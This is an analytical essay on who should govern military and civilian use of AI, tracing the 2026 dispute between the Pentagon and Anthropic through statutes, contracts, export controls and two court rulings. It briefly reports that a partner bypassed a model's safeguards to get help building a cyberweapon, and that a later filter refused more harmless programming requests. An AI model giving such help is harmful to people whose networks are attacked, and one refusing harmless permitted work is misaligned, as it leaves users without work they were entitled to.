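Hegseth claimed in February that the commander-in-chief and the American people "alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, as though the two always agreed. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, called this kind of claim "the myth of the mandate". Early presidents treated Congress as the people's representative. Andrew Jackson, in the 1830s, was the first to claim that his election gave him a mandate for his policies. He had some basis for this, since his campaign against the Bank of the United States had been the main issue in 1832. By 1908 Woodrow Wilson, then still an academic, was arguing that only the president spoke for the whole nation and that members of Congress spoke for localities.

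Dahl breaks the theory into four propositions:

1. An election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It reveals that more voters preferred the winner than any other candidate.
3. It also reveals that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies, and want them carried out.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees.

Dahl accepts the first two. The third may be false, which would leave the fourth without support. Ronald Reagan's running mate announced a string of mandates on election night in 1980, after a victory with 50.9% of the vote. Landslides are not much better evidence of a mandate. Dahl draws on Stanley Kelley's analysis of surveys from 1964 and 1972, when Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon won easily. Large majorities of the people who cared about certain issues agreed with the winner on them, but no more than 21% of respondents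 gave any one of those policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party.

Trump won in 2024 with just under half of the popular vote, and probably few people voted for him because of his views on the licence terms of AI models. The theory of the mandate may even count against him. As Kelley states it, a government should not make major innovations, except in emergencies, until voters have had a chance to consider them in an election. A president who followed this rule would campaign on AI surveillance before starting it.

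Dahl's standard is so strict that he thinks elections don't give congressional majorities such a mandate either, so it can't show that Congress should win every dispute. He thinks an election does confer "the legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to seek the adoption of one's policies by constitutional means. That is close to what other theorists call a free mandate, and it gives Trump a far better claim than Amodei to command an army, but it does not support the word "alone".

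### With, without and against Congress

A president's constitutional power to act depends largely on Congress. In *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's express or implied authorisation. The middle category is the "zone of twilight", where Congress has been silent. A president who acts against Congress's will has the least power, and can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives the presidency and Congress cannot take away. Jackson put Truman's seizure of the steel mills in this third category.

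Jackson was writing about legal power, but his categories are also a fair guide to democratic mandates. In the first, the president and Congress, which are elected separately, both support the act. In the third, the president is defying Congress. The guide's main weakness is that a president may be acting with the authorisation of a Congress that voted decades ago and never imagined the use.

Truman had argued that troops in Korea needed the steel. Jackson replied that commanding the army and navy does not make a president commander of the country's industries. The distinction fits the Anthropic dispute, since choosing software for a drone is close to the core of military command, while choosing it for a defence contractor's payroll office is far from it.

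The administration threatened or used three powers that Congress had delegated. The first, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The Act applies most clearly when the government wants more of something that a company already sells. But Hegseth wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic had never offered, and possibly wanted it retrained. It is uncertain whether the Act covers either demand.

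The second power, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress decided to protect military systems from a globalised technology industry. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains, it lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, but the memorandum justifying it is dated March 2 and came from Michael, who ran research and engineering. Nothing in the record described any less intrusive measure the Pentagon had considered.

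The third, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 statute and gives a similar power to the heads of civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. It covers sabotage by any person, while section 3252 covers only sabotage by an adversary. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, though an agency can postpone this for urgent national security reasons. Hegseth used both sections against Anthropic.

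| Executive act | Relation to Congress |
|---|---|
| Buying AI from another supplier | With Congress, which funds the purchase and leaves the choice to the agency |
| Requiring an all-lawful-uses clause | With Congress on contracting in general, but without it on this term |
| Designating a supplier a supply chain risk | With Congress if officials meet the statute's conditions, otherwise against it |
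| Barring contractors from any business with the supplier | Probably against Congress, which limited section 3252 to certain systems |
| Compelling supply without the restrictions | With Congress if the Defense Production Act reaches that far, otherwise without it |

The acts that punished Anthropic needed the most authority from Congress and had the least secure claim to it.

### The memorandum of January 9

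A government can make policy without using any of these powers by writing the same term into all its contracts. In a memorandum issued as the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth gave an under secretary 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also launched a project to develop AI agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

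A clause that every supplier must sign works much like a regulation. But an agency usually has to publish a draft regulation and consider comments, whereas Hegseth only had to sign a memorandum. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract".

A supplier's remedies also depend on the type of contract. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a flexible form the Regulation doesn't cover, and Tillipman thinks the later AI deals probably are as well. In such an agreement the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Even under an ordinary contract, a supplier who thinks the government is breaching the terms must typically keep performing and seek money later, after the surveillance has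 happened.

### Who decides what is lawful

Critics of the "any lawful use" clause argue that it leaves much of the decision to the agency using the system, which first decides what the law allows and wrote some of that law itself. The secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In a June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to do so within 90 days and then to review the directive every year. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Michael, who was demanding that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, was therefore also in charge of a body that could change which uses were lawful.

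The executive can't rewrite the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and a court may eventually reject its reading of either. The criticism that the executive sets its own limits is therefore strongest for autonomous weapons, where most of the limits come from departmental policy. For surveillance, the greater problem is that some practices aren't restricted by statute and the agency interprets the statutes in secret.

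The Pentagon replies that a commander planning a strike has to know that the software will do whatever the law permits, and can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to agree. Michael had feared that Anthropic might disable its model during an operation, and Trump later ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company could disable a system the troops depend on. The White House memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for civil liberties at every level of command.

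Somebody has to interpret the law before a court does, and the Pentagon has the better argument about who that should be. A police officer at the door decides whether a search is lawful, and nobody thinks the manufacturer of the battering ram should decide instead. An officer who gets it wrong can face discipline or prosecution, and the officer's superiors answer to elected leaders, while a company's lawyers are not accountable in either way.

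This doesn't settle who should be able to change the rules. Predictability may even favour the developer's approach, since commanders can plan around a written ban more easily than around a directive that can be revised every year. But the commander's complaint is fair when a filter might block a request without warning. Voters also can't hold civilian leaders to account for a classified legal interpretation.

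### OpenAI's terms and their amendment

OpenAI's contract is a test of whether a developer can accept the all-lawful-uses clause and keep its own restrictions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the deal, lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The original contract language was less definite. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The bar would no longer apply if those requirements were removed.

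OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen it. The excerpt it published only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Other parts of the contract may fix this, but Tillipman points out that outsiders can't tell how the freeze works without the full text.

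After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the parties had agreed on the wording by the next day but had not formally signed it. The new text forbids the Pentagon to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

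Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the ban. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which might mean that it forbids only what the law already forbids. And the word "intentionally" might let the Pentagon keep information about Americans that an AI system produced as a by-product of another task. These are serious problems, but the sentence on purchased data still seems to go beyond the law. Agencies may lawfully buy such data, and the sentence bans using it to track Americans. On paper, that limit isn't confined to mass surveillance. This gives some support, at least on surveillance, to OpenAI's claim that its contract includes the safeguards Anthropic wanted.

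OpenAI relies mainly on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, its own cleared engineers are involved, and it operates a "safety stack" of filters that it can update. These safeguards could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a contract can't do. They also give OpenAI something close to the power that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. Under Trump's June memorandum, no company should be able to "prevent use of" a system that troops depend on, and a filter that blocks a lawful request does that. Perhaps officials will read the memorandum as covering only sudden shutdowns. If they read it literally, they will have to ask OpenAI to give up its best safeguard or decide that troops don't depend on its models.

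### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has retreated from the Pentagon's standard while drafting a clause for civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft of March 6, was a clause that a contracting officer "must insert" in contracts for AI. The law firm Baker Botts describes the draft's licence as irrevocable, valid for "any lawful Government purpose", and taking priority over the supplier's own terms. Tillipman adds that the draft would have barred an AI system from refusing to answer on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies.

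GSA published a revised version of the clause on June 17 and asked for public comments. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision pulls back from the sweeping licence and gives suppliers written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA terminates a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

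Most commenters on procurement rules are suppliers and their lawyers, so the process is not much like a vote. Still, GSA had to show its draft to the people it would bind, and it then changed its position on the most contested term. Hegseth's memorandum included no step for public comment.

### When the executive added a restriction

In June 2026 the roles reversed, and the government restricted the use of Anthropic's models. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals except lawful permanent residents,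 whether inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the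 military intelligence risk in the letter, but the order also applied to Canadians and Danes.

Using a model may also not count as exporting it. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The government's best response is that a rival could question a model millions of times and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but doubts it.

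By Justice Jackson's categories, Lutnick claimed to act with Congress, but on remote access he was probably acting without it. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give the department this power, which suggests that members thought the department lacked it, but the bill had not become law. He may also have skipped a required step. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked him whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. If it was obliged to and didn't, the order comes closer to the third category, acting against Congress.

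The two sides also disputed the facts, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it help build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

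If Sacks was right about the danger, the executive was the proper body to act. Congress can't pass a bill over a weekend, and a model that helps people attack computer networks can do a lot of damage in a month. The need for speed is a good reason to delegate emergency power to an agency, but it hardly justifies letting the agency act without giving evidence, on grounds written for another purpose, and with no expiry date. An order that expired after two weeks unless the department published its reasons would have been just as fast.

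The order ended through negotiation, in which customers had no part. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted American partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more of customers' harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks' work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

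Someone who thinks elected government should control AI can approve of this outcome more easily than of a company deciding alone. But a few officials and executives had again settled public policy in private, the method critics had attacked in February. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. It dropped the case once access returned, so no judge decided whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

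## Courts: authority without election

No judge ruled on the Commerce Department's order, but two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, held most of them unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the measures by two votes to one. None of the four judges was elected. Someone who agrees with Hegseth that unelected executives shouldn't overrule the Pentagon might ask why an unelected judge in San Francisco should.

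### What mandate a judge has

Federal judges are as many steps from the voters as the secretary of defense, since the president nominates both and the Senate confirms them. But the president can dismiss a secretary at will, while a judge can stay for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, has sat on the D.C. Circuit since President George H. W. Bush appointed her in 1990, and Americans under 56 were too young to vote in the election that made him president.

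Judges have less freedom than other officials to choose what they decide. They have to wait for someone with a real injury to sue, hear both sides and usually explain the result in writing. A judge who holds that an official exceeded a statute is enforcing a decision that elected legislators made, and hardly needs a separate mandate. Congress can also undo the ruling by changing the statute. If a judge refuses to apply a statute because it violates the Constitution, the public can reverse the ruling only through a constitutional amendment or a change of mind among the judges. The democratic objection to courts is mainly about this power to set statutes aside.

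### What Waldron and Ely would let courts block

Jeremy Waldron's best-known statement of that objection is "The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006). Waldron assumes a society with a decent elected legislature, decent courts, and citizens who mostly care about rights but disagree in good faith about what they are. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and Waldron sees no reason to expect better answers from judges than from legislators. Judges have to connect their conclusions to old texts and precedents, which can leave little room for the moral question itself. Waldron thinks the British Parliament discussed the ethics of abortion more fully in the 1960s than the US Supreme Court did in *Roe v. Wade*.

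Waldron also points out that judges, like legislators, settle disagreements by counting votes, so a 2–1 ruling is a majority decision by three people. Citizens whose side loses in the legislature at least had an equal say in choosing its members, but they had no equal say in choosing the judges.

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely agreed that judges shouldn't impose their own values on a legislature. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that their job was narrower: to keep the democratic process open. He thought courts should act when the people in power prevent others from replacing them, for example by restricting free speech or voting rights, or when prejudice stops a majority from taking a minority's interests seriously.

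Neither book nor article was about AI, but their arguments can be applied to it:

| Use of AI | Waldron | Ely |
|---|---|---|
| Congress authorises AI analysis of everyone's purchased location data | Courts should apply the statute | Courts should probably apply it, because the majority's own voters are tracked too |
| Congress authorises the same analysis for one unpopular religious group | Courts should apply it, unless most citizens no longer care about the group's rights | Courts may block it |
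| An agency starts either programme without a statute | Outside the argument, so courts may stop an agency that lacks legal authority | Courts may stop it and so make Congress decide |
| A statute orders AI to clean up voter rolls, and the system mostly removes the opposition's voters | The argument lapses, because the legislature is no longer fairly elected | Courts may block it |
| The army uses autonomous weapons in a war that Congress authorised | Courts should leave it to Congress | Courts should leave it to Congress |

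The first row is the least certain. If mass surveillance makes opposition harder to organise, a programme that tracks everyone also protects the people in office, and Ely would have a reason to let courts block it. Judges would have to estimate how much surveillance discourages dissent, and reasonable people disagree about this as much as they do about rights. Waldron replies to theories like Ely's that citizens should settle disputes about fair procedure too, and that having judges choose a procedure doesn't make it more democratic.

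That reply works fairly well for ordinary disputes, such as how to draw electoral districts when several methods are defensible. It is much weaker when a government punishes its critics, because citizens who are afraid to speak can't correct the government's mistake at the next election.

Waldron's argument has little bearing on either Anthropic ruling, since neither court struck down an Act of Congress. Both courts were checking whether the executive had obeyed Congress and the Constitution. Waldron explicitly leaves that kind of review out of his argument, and a legislature that wants officials to obey its statutes needs someone to check that they do.

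### The two rulings side by side

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Congress sent challenges under them to different courts.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
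| Acts reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation | The designation |
| Main evidence | Officials' public statements, Emil Michael's memorandum, and Anthropic's undisputed account of how deployed models work | Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude, past refusals, the dispute over the Venezuela operation, and Michael's memorandum |
| Deference | On real security risks, but not on whether the stated reason was genuine | On predicting risks and balancing them |
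| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

### Judge Lin: retaliation for speech

Under the First Amendment, a company that claims retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

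The government argued that contract negotiations are not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had argued in public about how far the military should use AI, which is a matter of public concern. As evidence of the government's motive, she relied largely on officials' own writing. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishment also came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

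The government had a good answer to this. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the measures came only after it rejected a contract term. The government said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

Lin gave two replies. First, the restrictions had been in force for two years while Anthropic received security clearances and praise, and nobody had recorded a concern about its trustworthiness until the dispute became public. Second, the government stated in its own filings that it feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, so signing on February 27 would not have removed the risk. The second reply is clever but inconclusive, because the Pentagon might have trusted a company that signed. The first is stronger, although the demand to drop the restrictions was only a few months old.

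Courts usually give the government more room to react to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by other people. They balance the speaker's interest against the government's need to get its work done. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a boycott covering a contractor's private business goes beyond a customer's powers. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

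### Judge Lin: notice, the statute and the remedy

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to warn a company and hear its answer before it damages the company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for public contracts. Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labelled the laser-sensor maker Hesai a Chinese military company. The court held that, without a specific need for urgency, the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let Hesai respond before applying the label.

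A warning might well have made a difference in Anthropic's case, because Michael's main fear was that the company could disable Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. In a declaration on March 17, Michael still called such interference "reasonably likely". A second declaration a week later covered only the risk from future versions. Lin counted this change among several signs that the security rationale was a pretext. Another was that Michael had finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion.

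Lin also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that contractors had every reason to take him literally.

Judge Lin cancelled the designation and the boycott, and decided that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request to suspend the injunction for seven days. But the Pentagon did not have to use Claude, and it could still end its contracts by lawful means. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had no constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. The company had barely argued the point. Lin objected to Trump's order because he had given it to punish speech, which leaves open whether a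 president could give the same order for an ordinary reason.

### The D.C. Circuit: what Anthropic does, not why

Congress requires anyone challenging a designation under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, the three judges who later decided Anthropic's case refused to suspend its designation while the case was pending. According to MeriTalk, they described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". They weighed this against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

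Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reading of the statute depends on two ordinary verbs in Section 4713, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny a function when it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

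The company's motives therefore did not matter. The majority said it had no reason to doubt that they were noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. So the majority did not need evidence that Anthropic was planning sabotage, which Lin had looked for and not found.

This reading covers many suppliers. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs filters on the Pentagon's use of its models. The majority could answer that the statute allows a designation but does not require one, and that the secretary must still find it necessary for national security. But most developers would then have no real protection except the secretary's restraint.

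The other conditions did not restrain Hegseth much either. Section 4713 requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Axios reported that at oral argument, Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could simply stop doing business with the company, and the government's lawyer said it had needed to act quickly. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

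Hegseth had also skipped the usual advance notice, citing urgency. The majority found any error in this harmless because Anthropic had made its case after the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority also rejected the due process claim because it thought the need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards.

On the speech claim, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The court denied both of Anthropic's petitions, so the designation stayed in force.

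### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at oral argument (Whitford, 2026), but her dissent is entirely about the meaning of the statute.

Section 4713 covers the risk that a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Lawyers usually read a general word at the end of a list, such as "manipulate" here, in light of the specific words before it. For example, a rule against stealing, forging or otherwise handling library cards would not apply to the librarian who issues them. Henderson concluded that the statute is aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which shows that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors".

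Under the majority's reading, Henderson argued, a contractor that tells the Pentagon in advance which restrictions it will enforce poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In her view, Congress did not write the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

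The best argument for the majority is that Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, when it could easily have put it before all of them. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "adversary" in the 2010 statute, so it evidently wanted the newer law to reach further. But "any person" describes who can pose a risk, not what they have to do. An American employee who hides a flaw in military software may not be an adversary, and Henderson's reading would cover that employee too.

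Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary, and that Congress's record points to a different kind of threat. Henderson seems to have the better argument. If the majority were right, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" would add almost nothing, because "manipulate" would already cover both.

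Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she didn't need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. Her dissent therefore does not endorse Lin's view of the First Amendment.

### Where the rulings really conflict

Anthropic won in August and lost in September, but the second court did not contradict the first on the statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That definition covers adversaries who subvert systems, while the law in the second case covers anyone who manipulates a product. A company that openly refuses some uses can therefore fall under the broader law alone.

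The rulings also have compatible effects. After September, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still barred Hegseth from forbidding those contractors to use Claude for unrelated customers, and it barred agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing either of those orders.

The courts disagreed about motive. The same secretary made both designations on the same day, based on the same memorandum, so it is hard to see how one could be retaliation for speech and the other a response to a contract term. The courts disagreed partly because they focused on different speech. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, and it is easy to believe that it had not, since Amodei had supported regulation for years. Lin's finding was mainly about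 Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. The D.C. Circuit majority's conclusion doesn't really rebut that finding, because a government can object to a company's refusal and also want to punish the company for publicising it.

The two statutes use almost the same words about less intrusive measures, so their wording can't explain that disagreement. Lin found only boilerplate in the record and inferred that Hegseth had never properly considered an alternative. The D.C. Circuit accepted a sensible reason for rejecting the alternatives. Lin's approach fits the purpose of the condition better, because a lawyer can nearly always think of a sensible reason months after the decision.

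The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to deploy each new model and could have waited for Anthropic's answer. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The D.C. Circuit accepted that speed was necessary and gave weight to the failure of Anthropic's later response. But Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final, so his refusal to change it in June is weak evidence of what an earlier hearing would have achieved.

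### How far judges should defer on national security

Much of the disagreement is about how far judges should defer to an official's judgement instead of forming their own. The D.C. Circuit said questions involving "assessments of national security" call for "more deference". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao had already wondered at the oral argument whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

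Courts have good reasons to defer to officials, who see intelligence that judges don't, have to act before the evidence is complete, and know more about weapons. There is also a democratic reason, which is that voters can punish the president if the Pentagon keeps a dangerous product and soldiers die, but can do nothing to a judge who made the Pentagon keep it. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority making a version of this point, that in the American republic "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

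This argument about who should weigh a risk is sound, but it applies only when someone has actually weighed the risk. Voters can hold a president responsible for a security judgement only if the stated reason was the real one. If officials invoke security to punish a critic, deferring to them protects neither expertise nor accountability. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that courts have to separate genuine security judgements from pretextual ones before they defer.

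The usual warning against deference is *Korematsu*. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying the order that removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, largely because the army said the order was a military necessity. In 1983, a judge on the district court where Lin now sits threw out the conviction because the government had withheld intelligence that contradicted the army's claims. Anthropic's losses are trivial by comparison, but the judges in 1944 were also told they lacked the expertise to question a military judgement.

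Lin took her standard from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". But the government won that case, and the Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful methods. The quotation therefore shows only that judges have to look at the evidence before they defer, not that Anthropic should win.

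Lin had unusually good evidence. The government had publicly filed the whole administrative record, and it did not dispute Anthropic's account of the technology. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that a deal was close. A judge could find a pretext here without estimating how dangerous Claude was. In most security cases the evidence is classified and the officials are more discreet, so a judge who suspected a pretext would often be guessing. Lin's approach therefore protects developers less when the government is more careful.

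The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If judges wrongly block a designation, the Pentagon can still use ordinary procurement to stop buying the product, as Lin expressly allowed, though this might be slower, particularly where contractors have built Claude into their own software. If judges wrongly uphold one, other suppliers learn that disagreeing publicly can hurt their business, and voters hear less from the people who know the technology best. On Ely's view, wrongly upholding a designation is worse, because it damages the debate through which the public could correct a wrong decision to block one.

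### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argues in its petition that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. *Hesai* is probably one of them, because the court in that case refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The majority presumed something close to that about Anthropic.

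A week later, 17 former security officials from both parties' administrations, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, quotes their warning that "No other court can revisit it". They meant that Congress gave the D.C. Circuit alone the power to hear these challenges, so no other appeals court can issue a conflicting ruling, though the Supreme Court could still take the case.

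The full court had not decided the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant such petitions. But this case has a dissent, a new reading of a "rarely used" statute and consequences for every defence contractor, which are the usual reasons for granting a rehearing.

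### Who should set the limits?

Both courts were reviewing what the government had done to a supplier, so neither decided whether Anthropic's two restrictions were good policy or whether a developer should be able to impose them. Lin held that the government may not punish a company for defending its restrictions in public, but not that the Pentagon had to accept them. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could treat the restrictions as a risk to its supplies, without holding that the forbidden uses were lawful or wise. The former officials complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully use one, but neither court needed an answer to decide its case.

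The courts may never get a suitable case about the uses themselves. To challenge surveillance, a person normally has to show that the government has watched them or is about to, which is difficult if the programme is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show this. Suits over weapons are harder still. American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, and when its owners sued, the full D.C. Circuit held in 2010 that judges could not review the President's decision to attack.

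In *War and Responsibility* (1993), Ely suggested a way around part of this problem. He argued that judges should insist that Congress decide whether a war is justified, rather than decide it themselves. A court could similarly hold that an agency may not use AI to analyse the whole population's movements until Congress has clearly authorised it. Judges would still have to decide which uses of AI are serious enough to need a vote in Congress, but Congress could overrule them by voting.

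## Users and the polled public

People on both sides have claimed public support for their position on Anthropic's two restrictions, though neither court had to consider public opinion. Hegseth claimed to speak for the American people. Wiblin, defending Anthropic, asks whether it is "really so democratic to deny the people what they want," and cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions as unlimited military use.

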